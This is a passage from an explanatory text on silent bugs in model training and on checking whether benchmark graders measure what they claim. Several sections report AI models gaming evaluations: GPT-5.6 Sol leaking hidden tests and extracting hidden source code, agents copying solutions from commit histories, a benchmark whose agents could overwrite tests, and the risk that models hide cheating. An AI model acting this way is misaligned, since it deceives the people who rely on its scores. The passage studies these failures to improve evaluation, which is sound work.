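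The bug raised no exception, and the loss and accuracy looked normal. Each GPU kept using its own copy, and the rest of the model presumably adapted to the differences. The team would discover the conflict only when they merged the pieces from all the GPUs into one file, which they would have to do to use the finished model or to change how the software split it.

The developers found the problem by luck after 10 days, while investigating another error. They spent nine more days merging the weights and limiting the damage, although the paper elsewhere gives 12 days for diagnosis and repair. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues then reproduced the bug in a small language model to measure the effect of merging. Merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

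A program could have compared the copies after each step and found the bug almost at once. The design required them to match, but nobody had written a check for it.

### Silent bugs in shared code

The BLOOM bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that many teams use. Bugs in such libraries are especially hard to trace because users tend to suspect their own code first. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021), an early study of these bugs, collected 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the part of Google's TensorFlow library that most users work with directly. From these, three reviewers identified 77 reproducible bugs that the developers had confirmed and fixed, and that caused no crash, hang or error message.

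This is about 7% of the reports, but it does not measure how common silent bugs are, because users can only report bugs they notice. The reviewers also disagreed about 79 of the reports, so it was not always obvious which bugs counted as silent. The researchers then surveyed 103 users, who generally agreed that silent bugs have a significant impact, but this does not show how common the bugs are.

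In one of the reports, a user trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it, reloaded it and got 50%. Tambon and colleagues think the weights changed during loading. But the output they reproduce shows a loss of zero both before and after loading, which would be impossible if the model were wrong on half the examples. The reloaded program more likely miscalculated the accuracy. Either way, the user found the fault only by testing the model again when there seemed to be no reason to.

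Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used a language model to read old bug reports, find other functions with a similar purpose and write tests for the same kind of mistake. They found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, the library on which most of the tools in this section are built, and 74% of these bugs had existed for more than three years. A common test runs the same function on a CPU and a GPU and compares the results. It would have missed 96% of the bugs, because a mistake in the logic usually gives the same wrong result on both.

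Training errors can also come from the team's own code or from the machines. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes, six of which are also in their separate test set of 20. They traced 32% to users' code, 32% to frameworks, 12% to mathematical routines, 12% to hardware and its drivers, 8% to compilers and 4% to other causes. Seventy of the 88 came from software projects' GitHub issue pages, so the sample probably overstates the share of framework bugs. Even so, a team that reviews only its own code is likely to miss many errors.

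### Fitting one small batch

The quickest check is to train the model on a handful of examples until it has memorised them. A model with far more parameters than examples should do this easily. If it can't, something is probably wrong with the gradient, the optimiser or the loss.

The team can also check the loss before the first training step. An untrained classifier should give each of C classes a probability of about 1/C, so its cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, should be close to ln C, which is 2.30 for ten classes. If the loss starts at 9, the model is giving wrong classes high probability, usually because its initial weights are too large. This test does not apply to a model that is already trained.

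In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) measured how many faults such checks catch. He planted 17 kinds of silent fault, one at a time, in 103 working models from popular libraries, producing 1,411 faulty versions. A check counted as catching a fault only if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the original. The table compares three checks on some of these faults. The first requires the loss on one batch to fall by at least 10% within 100 steps. The second requires every trainable parameter to change after one step and the outputs to be valid numbers. The third is his own tool, torchtest2, which runs up to 18 checks, including stricter versions of the other two.

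| Planted fault | Fit one batch | Parameters change | torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients are not valid numbers | 98% | 78% | 96% |
| Step size is zero | 89% | 82% | 96% |
| Optimiser lacks the last layer's parameters | 5% | 82% | 96% |
| A layer exists but the model never uses it | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| A layer meant to stay fixed is trained | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| Model ignores the mask that hides padding | 0% | 0% | 93% |
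| Examples in a batch affect each other | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| **All 17 kinds** | **24%** | **44%** | **78%** |

Checking whether a model can fit one batch finds faults that stop learning altogether but misses nearly all others, because a model with a missing layer can still memorise a few examples. The check rarely raises a false alarm, and flagged only 2 of 100 healthy models in this set and none of 191 in a second set.

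A stricter version of the test catches more errors. In one real case, the code had frozen a model's new output layer along with its old layers, so only some normalisation layers could learn. The model passed the test that required a 10% fall in the loss. It failed torchtest2's version, which requires a 90% fall, but the corrected model passed. The stricter test also wrongly flagged 10 of the 103 healthy models when Gwardys allowed 100 steps, and 7 with 200 steps.

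The check takes seconds. The median run of torchtest2 took one second, and fitting the batch took about half of the total time. The models were small and ran on a laptop, but a version of GPT-2 with 91 million parameters took only six seconds. The main drawback of relying on this check is that it misses some faults, including any that appear only with several GPUs, the full data or a long run.

### Confirming which parameters change

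The next check is to save a copy of the parameters, take one training step and compare. A parameter that has not changed may belong to a layer that the model never uses, or it may not have been passed to the optimiser.

One user created the optimiser before wrapping the model in software for training on several GPUs. The wrapper replaced the model's parameters with new ones, but the optimiser kept its references to the old ones. The program ran normally, but the model learned nothing. Comparing the model's parameters before and after a training step would have exposed this immediately.

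The rule that every parameter must change gives too many false alarms, wrongly flagging 45 of the 191 healthy models in Gwardys's second set. Some designs start certain layers at zero, so the layers behind them get a gradient of exactly zero at the first step and start changing later. Other models contain parts that only a different task uses. The team should list which parameters it expects to change and which should stay fixed, and compare the result with that list. It should also distinguish a parameter with no gradient, which is disconnected from the loss, from one whose gradient is zero.

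Even then, the check confirms only that the parameters moved, not that they moved correctly. BLOOM's LayerNorm copies all changed at each step.

A similar test can check the model's outputs. Gwardys replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. This exposed a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used library timm, that could not have been seen in a loss curve. The code matched information from one image with parts of another, so the prediction for an image depended on which other images were in its batch. The model's output scores, which averaged 0.21 in size, changed by up to 0.01. A one-word correction reduced the difference to less than a millionth.

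Torchtest2 again detected 78% of the planted faults in the second set, which used model families that Gwardys had not used to develop the tool. It reported failures for 11 of the 191 healthy models, and some of those reports were correct. But Gwardys both wrote the tool and chose the faults, and nearly every kind of fault had a check designed to catch it, so a team using the tool would probably detect a much smaller share of its own bugs.

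His tests on real bugs are more informative. Of the 18 errors that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues have published, he judged that only three were of a kind the tool could detect. He could reproduce two of these, and the tool flagged both. A separate collection of 28 problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow included nine silent bugs, three of which the tool could detect in principle. Most of the others were in the code around the model, such as the training loop, the data loading or the communication between GPUs, where a test of a model and one batch will not find them.

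### Comparing with a simple reference

To find errors in the communication between GPUs, the team runs a small version of the model on a single GPU, where no such communication is needed, using simple code that it has good reason to trust. It then checks whether the multi-GPU program gives the same results. The tool TTrace automates this comparison.

TTrace gives both programs the same initial parameters and data, and runs one training step. It records the values that enter and leave each part of the model, along with the gradients and updated parameters, and reassembles the pieces that the distributed program has spread over several GPUs. For a set of values A from the reference and the matching set B from the other program, it computes the relative error

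‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

This error is almost never zero, even without a bug. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Large models use number formats with only two or three significant digits, and rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Jiang, Fu and colleagues derive that the expected relative error in a forward pass through L layers should grow roughly in proportion to L · ε, where ε is the rounding error of the number format. Their argument assumes well-behaved layers, which they prove are likely in newly initialised transformers (the usual design for language models).

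TTrace sets the threshold by running the reference twice, the second time with the inputs changed by about ε. The difference between the runs shows how much a harmless disturbance grows as it passes through the model. In the two bugs that Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted, the errors reached about 100ε, while ordinary rounding errors were close to ε.

An error in the first layer usually affects every later layer, so TTrace can also overwrite the inputs to each part with identical values in both programs. Only the faulty part then gives different outputs in the two programs.

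TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA libraries for training large models. It also found three new bugs in the latest releases. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper. TTrace detected the wrong word codes in 54 seconds, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes by watching the loss.

Users add fewer than ten lines to their own code, but they also have to describe how the distributed program splits each part of the model. Writing the reference program and keeping it up to date takes more work. The comparison misses mistakes that both programs share, and comparing only a single step at the start misses errors that begin later, such as a fault in saving the model. A team can do a smaller version of the same check by hand. If it has written its own loss function, it can calculate the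 loss for three short examples with a plain loop and compare the results with the function's output.

### Checking invariants during the run

A test before the run can't find a bug that depends on the full data or hundreds of GPUs, so some checks have to run during training. These checks test invariants, which are conditions that should hold throughout the run. A team can write a few by hand: each optimiser step changes the parameters, the program clears old gradients before computing new ones, and all copies of a weight match.

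Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck to infer such rules automatically from runs that work. It records which functions a program calls, in what order and with what settings, and how the model and optimiser change. It then tries to fit five templates to these records, such as two values always being equal, one event always happening during another, or several functions always running in a fixed order.

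To derive the BLOOM rule, TrainCheck starts with the hypothesis that any two sets of weights are equal. It compares three records: a LayerNorm weight on the first GPU, the same weight on the second GPU, and part of a layer that the software has split. The first two match, and the third differs from both. TrainCheck then looks for conditions that hold only for the matching pair. Those two records have the same name, come from different GPUs and belong to a layer that is not split. TrainCheck drops the condition of being on a GPU, because all three records meet it. The remaining conditions become the rule's precondition, so the rule is that copies of an unsplit weight on different GPUs must be equal.

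The precondition is essential because the guess is usually false without it. In the full records, 38 pairs of weights broke the guess for each pair that satisfied it, so a method that kept only guesses that usually hold would have discarded the one needed to catch the bug. TrainCheck inferred the rule from a run on two GPUs. When the researchers reproduced the BLOOM bug, the faulty clipping began in the second step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

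TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 reproduced errors, each within one step of when the fault first took effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close to it in the other 8. The 20 cases are a small, selected sample, and six of them came from the earlier study that guided its design. But TrainCheck also found six new bugs behind unresolved user reports, which is good evidence that it works on errors its designers had not seen.

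One of the two errors TrainCheck missed made training stop early because the program had miscounted the total number of steps. The other corrupted the model while saving it. TrainCheck does not track ordinary variables such as a step count. It stores only a fingerprint of each set of weights, so it can detect that two copies differ but not by how much. It also cannot analyse code that a compiler has optimised or that is not in Python.

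The team needs healthy runs that use the same features as its own. TrainCheck detected 82% to 91% of the errors it was able to catch when given two closely related example programs, and 76% when given five general tutorials. One missed bug involved a feature that appeared in only 1 of 15 available tutorials. If the "healthy" examples contain a bug, TrainCheck may learn the faulty behaviour as a rule.

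On 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false-positive rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs. Users can still have many false alarms to read, because TrainCheck infers thousands of rules. For the user whose optimiser held the wrong parameters, it reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. The researchers say the rest were easy to dismiss, for instance because they concerned a function that the user's model does not contain.

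Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report a slowdown of typically under 2%. With 100 rules, five of the nine programs they measured stayed below that figure. Two others slowed by 11% and 17%, and two toy programs slowed by 40% and 63%. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours, but a team has to do that only once for each set of examples.

### Repeating a step on other hardware

Correct code can still give wrong results if a chip miscalculates. Engineers call this silent data corruption. A defective chip may work for months and then make errors only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training.

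In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so any two healthy machines gave exactly the same results, and any difference had to come from the hardware.

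In comparisons of individual parts of the model, three machines made no errors, while the worst got almost 3% of the values wrong in one kind of calculation. The errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size. This fits the earlier formula, because an error this small barely changes the direction of a step.

During training from scratch, every faulty machine had nearly the same loss as its healthy partner, but their weights steadily diverged. One faulty machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift like the others.

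This drift is often harmless. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing language model on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if a healthy machine had trained on the same data in a different order. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got none of the questions in one set right, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. On other machines the loss jumped earlier, and the models had time to recover.

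The researchers tried to detect the errors with checksums, extra sums that should agree if a matrix multiplication is correct, but found them unreliable. They suggest recomputing instead. In large runs, many groups of machines hold copies of the same model and work on different data. One extra group could repeat another group's work at each step, switching to a different group each time, and compare the gradients.

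With 100 groups, this would add about 1% to the hardware and check each group once every 100 steps. That works well for a chip that is wrong all the time. If a group makes errors in only one step in 50, each check has a 2% chance of catching it, so detection would take 5,000 steps on average. Checking more often requires more hardware.

The repeated step has to run on different hardware, since a defective chip can make the same mistake twice. It also has to perform its operations in the same order, or rounding differences will look like faults. Tests outside the real run can miss errors. One machine made errors at every step under a normal load but very few when the researchers slowed it down to inspect its intermediate results. Since all 15 machines had failed the provider's tests, the study can't show how often a faulty machine passes them.

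Recomputing on a second machine detects faulty chips but not faulty code, because both machines run the same program. It would not have detected the BLOOM bug, which was in the software on every machine.

### What all five checks take for granted

Each of these checks compares the training run with a reference for what it should compute, such as a list of parameters, a simpler program, earlier runs or another machine. None of them can show that the reference matches what the team wants.

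The support team's model of closed tickets would pass all these checks, as would a language model trained on a wrong reward. The support team's model can memorise ten tickets, its parameters change as expected, and it would match a reference program to within rounding error.

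## Checking that the evaluation measures what it claims

A model's test score does not show whether the grader works. The team relies on the score to find bad data, training bugs and badly chosen rewards, so one fault in the evaluation can hide all of them. A faulty grader can also hide an improvement by rejecting better answers.

### How grader errors change a score

A grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Let p be the share of tasks that the model really solves, r the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The score is

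s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

The table applies this to two made-up models on 1,000 tasks. The grader rejects 15% of each model's correct answers. It accepts 5% of model A's wrong answers but 40% of model B's. The difference arises because B's developers trained it against this grader, and its wrong answers now tend to look right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks really solved | 800 | 700 |
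| Correct answers accepted | 680 | 595 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 120 |
| **Score** | **69.0%** | **71.5%** |

Model B ranks above model A even though it is ten points worse. If the grader had the same error rates on B as on A, it would shrink the gap from ten points to eight but still rank the models correctly. A perfect model would then score 85%, and a model that solved nothing would score 5%.

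A team that knows r and a can solve the equation for p:

p = (s − a) / (1 − r − a).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) derives the same formula for labels that a language model assigns. For model A it gives (0.69 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.80, which is correct. But if the team measures the error rates on model A and applies them to model B, it gets 0.83 for a model that solves 70% of its tasks. The correction makes that estimate worse, so the team needs to measure the error rates separately for each model.

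The correction also makes the estimate of p less precise. If the team scores model A on 500 tasks and estimates r and a from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for p runs from about 71% to 89%. With a perfect grader, it would run from about 76% to 84%.

Language models used as graders can have high error rates. In a study that AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* summarises, 14 models judged feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. If a judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, a fall in true success from 90% to 50% lowers the score only from 94% to 86%. True success can still be calculated from the score and these two rates, but the calculation divides by their difference, 0.21, so any error in the measured score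 becomes almost five times larger. Judges may do better on other tasks, which is a reason to measure their error rates on the task at hand.

### Audits of three benchmarks

For a year or more, developers of leading models have relied on benchmarks with substantial grader errors. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a problem report from GitHub and the code as it stood before the repair. The grader runs tests that the model cannot see, some to check the repair and others to check that existing features still work. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers on each, to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

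Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution did not need. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description omitted. The original repair for one such task fixed three reported issues, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

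OpenAI also found contamination, a form of leakage in which benchmark material ends up in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to that parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description.

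This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination adds to a score. Its claim that recent gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible but unproven. Unfair tests make contamination more damaging, because a model that has memorised the name `get_annotation` passes where an equally capable model that hasn't fails.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged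 tasks and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

The model with the top score, 80.3%, must have passed some broken tasks. Without them, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers' count, so the broken tasks it passed make up at least 7.7% or 14.4% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs. On others, the model may have guessed the hidden requirement or known the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

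The errors in FrontierMath are more surprising, because expert mathematicians wrote its problems specifically for the benchmark and reviewed each other's work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, completed the first 300 problems in February 2025 and added 50 harder ones that June, according to the website systems-analysis.ru. In the second version, released on 12 June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

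Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. Second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's estimate at the original release was 7%, and at one later point it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Since the early subsample was random, selection bias cannot explain the low estimate. The early reviewers most likely missed errors that the later review caught, though chance may have contributed, and the 42% may include smaller errors than the early reviewers counted.

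The corrections raised all models' scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to posts by Epoch AI collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The formula predicts this when a grader rejects correct answers from every model at about the same rate. The old version was therefore more reliable for comparing models than for judging how much mathematics a model could do.

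| Benchmark | In use before the audit | What reviewers examined | Faulty share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | 138 of 500 tasks, which a model often failed | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | At least 8 months | 286 of 731 tasks, which a filter flagged | At least 27% (agents) or 34% (engineers) |
| FrontierMath | 15 months (hardest problems: 11) | All 350 problems, with AI assistance | 42% |

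### Why failures get more scrutiny than passes

The table's 16% for SWE-bench Verified is much lower than the 59.4% that OpenAI reported. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a good model kept failing and found about 82 faulty ones, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks but only 16% of the benchmark's 500. Quoting 59.4% as the benchmark's error rate assumes that the other 362 tasks are just as bad. Unfair tests are almost certainly less common among those tasks, because they are one of the main reasons a good model keeps failing a task.

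A made-up benchmark shows how large this effect can be. Of its 1,000 tasks, 100 have strict tests that reject most correct answers, 100 have lax tests that accept most wrong answers, and 800 have sound tests. A model correctly solves 80% of the tasks in each group. It passes 10 of the strict tasks, 95 of the lax ones and 640 of the sound ones, so it scores 74.5% instead of 80%.

If the team audits the 255 failures, it finds strict tests in 90 of them (35%) and lax tests in 5 (2%), although each kind of fault affects 10% of the benchmark. If the team then repairs the strict tests, the score rises from below the true 80% to 81.5%, because the lax tests are still there.

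OpenAI's audits probably undercount lax tests too. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an incomplete repair that passes is not recorded as a failure. Even among the flagged tasks, engineers and agents disagreed most about lax tests. Engineers most often chose them as the problem in tasks that make up 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

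Engineers also have ordinary reasons to check failures more carefully than passes. When a capable model fails an easy task, they suspect the test and inspect it, but a pass is the result they hoped for, so they have less reason to look. A developer that publishes scores has an interest in finding tests that are too strict, but little in finding ones that are too lax.

### Choices made after grading

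Even if the grader marks every answer correctly, the published number can depend on how the team analyses the marks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a figure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

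where h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2026, a year after releasing its original time-horizon data, METR corrected a mistake in this fit. The procedure had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow (METR, 2026). This matters most for strong models, because most of the test tasks are shorter than their horizon and the curve has to extend beyond most of the data. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its curve reaches 50% at 4 hours when β is 1, but at 5.7 hours when β is 0.8. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Such penalties are a standard statistical technique, so the program ran normally and its results looked reasonable.

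The curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for those failures. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

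METR found that reasonable alternative methods mostly gave results inside its published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The intervals therefore fairly described METR's uncertainty, and readers who quoted only the central figure claimed more precision than the estimate had.

Even the intervals were not much help for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because the estimate depends almost completely on how METR (2026) scores attempts in which the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained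 the expected answer.

| How METR scores detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task without cheating, which may understate its ability. Leaving such attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Scoring them as successes puts a model in the position of model B in the earlier example. The standard method seems the best of the three for most purposes, but any cheating that METR did not detect still counts as success.

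METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Running answers with a known grade

A team can test its evaluation before it tests any model. The easiest way is to run an agent that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had faults in their tasks, such as shortcuts or tasks that had become impossible, and seven had faults in their grading. All ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

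One of the ten, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader records a success if the agent leaves the booking database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response therefore scores 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o that scored 35%. Some other tasks only require the answer to contain a certain piece of text, so an agent can pass them by printing the entire database, which brings the score to 40%.

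Zhu and colleagues describe these figures as the amount by which τ-bench overestimates performance. That is true for the do-nothing agent but not for every agent, since a good one would also refuse the forbidden requests. The problem is that doing nothing earns the same credit as understanding the rules. A team that keeps such tasks should at least publish the do-nothing agent's score beside those of the real agents.

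The next check is to submit answers the team knows are correct. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section had stopped working because the websites they used had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. A team that reran a known solution to each task every month would quickly notice when a task stopped working.

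The reference solution alone is not enough to show whether a test is too strict. In the SWE-bench task with the hidden function name, the reference passes because it contains `get_annotation`. The team also needs a correct solution from somebody who has not seen the reference.

The team should also test the grader on answers it knows are wrong but that are nearly right, because most graders reject nonsense. KernelBench asks for GPU programs and checks them on random inputs. These inputs contained different numbers but always had the same shape and memory layout, so programs that would fail on other inputs could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Testing the grader with a program deliberately written to work only for that shape and layout would have exposed the gap.

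CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications, had a similar fault. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then measures the delay. The grader checked only whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, so agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 points. Zhu and colleagues fixed the fault while revising the benchmark.

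Finally, somebody should try to tamper with the grader. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a system that the agent could modify. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests but not from overwriting them. An agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, but that does not mean the published scores were obtained this way.

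### Regrading a random sample

Prepared answers test the grader only for mistakes the team can imagine. To find other mistakes, someone has to regrade real answers by hand. The sample should be random and include both passes and failures, and the person regrading should not see the grader's verdict before deciding.

This also gives a simpler way to estimate true success. Let f be the share of passes that turn out to be wrong, and g the share of failures that turn out to be correct. Then

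p = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g.

If the team regrades 100 passes and 100 failures from each of the two models described at the start of this section, it should expect roughly the following results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Wrong answers among 100 passes | 1 or 2 | 17 |
| Correct answers among 100 failures | 39 | 37 |
| Estimated true success | 80% | 70% |

The two models differ in their passes, but their failures look almost the same, so a team that regraded only the failures would raise both scores and leave model B in first place. With samples of this size, the 95% intervals are about ±3 points for model A and ±6 for model B, usually narrow enough to rank the models correctly.

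The rates f and g are easy to confuse with a and r. For model A, the grader rejects 15% of correct answers, but 39% of the answers it rejects are correct.

### Reading transcripts

A grader that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish between an agent that solved the task and one that found the solution somewhere. The difference is often visible in the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote, ran and received. Copying from a commit history is easy to see there, as was GPT-5.2's memory of the `edit_only` parameter.

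Reading randomly chosen transcripts is a good start. If an agent cheats in 5% of its passes, someone who reads 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. After that, it makes sense to read the results that look strange. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking whether agents consistently fail easy tasks, which may be impossible, or succeed only on difficult ones, which may have a shortcut. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents always succeeded at one kind of attack because they could contact the target server directly, without going through the application they were supposed to attack. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

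Transcripts have limits as evidence, because a model can write down a memorised solution with no sign of where it came from. METR also warns that models may learn to evade detection, so if a later model shows much less cheating, the team still has to find out whether it cheats less or hides it better.

### Comparing with a second measure

A benchmark can pass all these checks and still measure something other than what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample that two of them coded,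 and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. The review is still good evidence that a team cannot assume somebody else has checked what a benchmark measures.

Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. This comparison matters because test questions can differ from real ones in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers. It is also useful to compare results on new questions of the same kind. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on similar new questions, which suggests that the original questions had contaminated the training data.

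For coding, METR (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these.

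The maintainers were therefore imperfect graders too. METR corrected for this by dividing the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a 34% approval rate becomes 50%. This is the earlier formula with r = 0.32 and a = 0. The correction assumes that maintainers never accept a bad solution, and that they reject good ones equally often whether a model or a person wrote them.

After this correction, the automated scores were on average 24 points higher than the maintainers' approval rates, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the automated grader was wrong to pass them. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. The tests were not meant to check for these faults, so these cases show that code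 can pass the tests without being usable.

The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their code after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models couldn't do better. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

METR also had maintainers review 31 solutions that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution to only one of those problems, though with so few problems, a 95% interval for the true rate extends to about 19%. OpenAI found unfair tests in most of the problems it audited, but it had chosen problems that a model kept failing, where unfair tests are most common. It also asked whether a correct solution could fail, while METR asked whether particular solutions, many of which were probably just wrong, deserved to pass. The benchmark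 can understate how many problems a model solves even if it overstates how much of the model's code a maintainer would accept.

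## Checking a system that is already in use

A model can pass every test before release and still give bad answers in use, because the software that serves it has a fault or because its users' inputs differ from the test cases. Service metrics such as uptime, response time and error rate rarely reveal this.

None of these depends on what an answer contains. A server sends the status code 200, meaning success, whether the answer is right or wrong. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software that serves language models, includes several that leave these monitors normal, such as dropping earlier turns of a conversation or substituting a cheaper model. Bajaj describes an Air Canada chatbot that told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow. A tribunal held the airline liable, but in the service logs the exchange would have looked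 like any other answered request.

To know whether a system's answers are right, a team needs the true outcomes. These often arrive late, as when a lender has to wait years to see whether a borrower repays. They may also be incomplete. The lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. For much of what a chatbot writes, nobody records whether it was correct.

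### Three bugs in serving Claude

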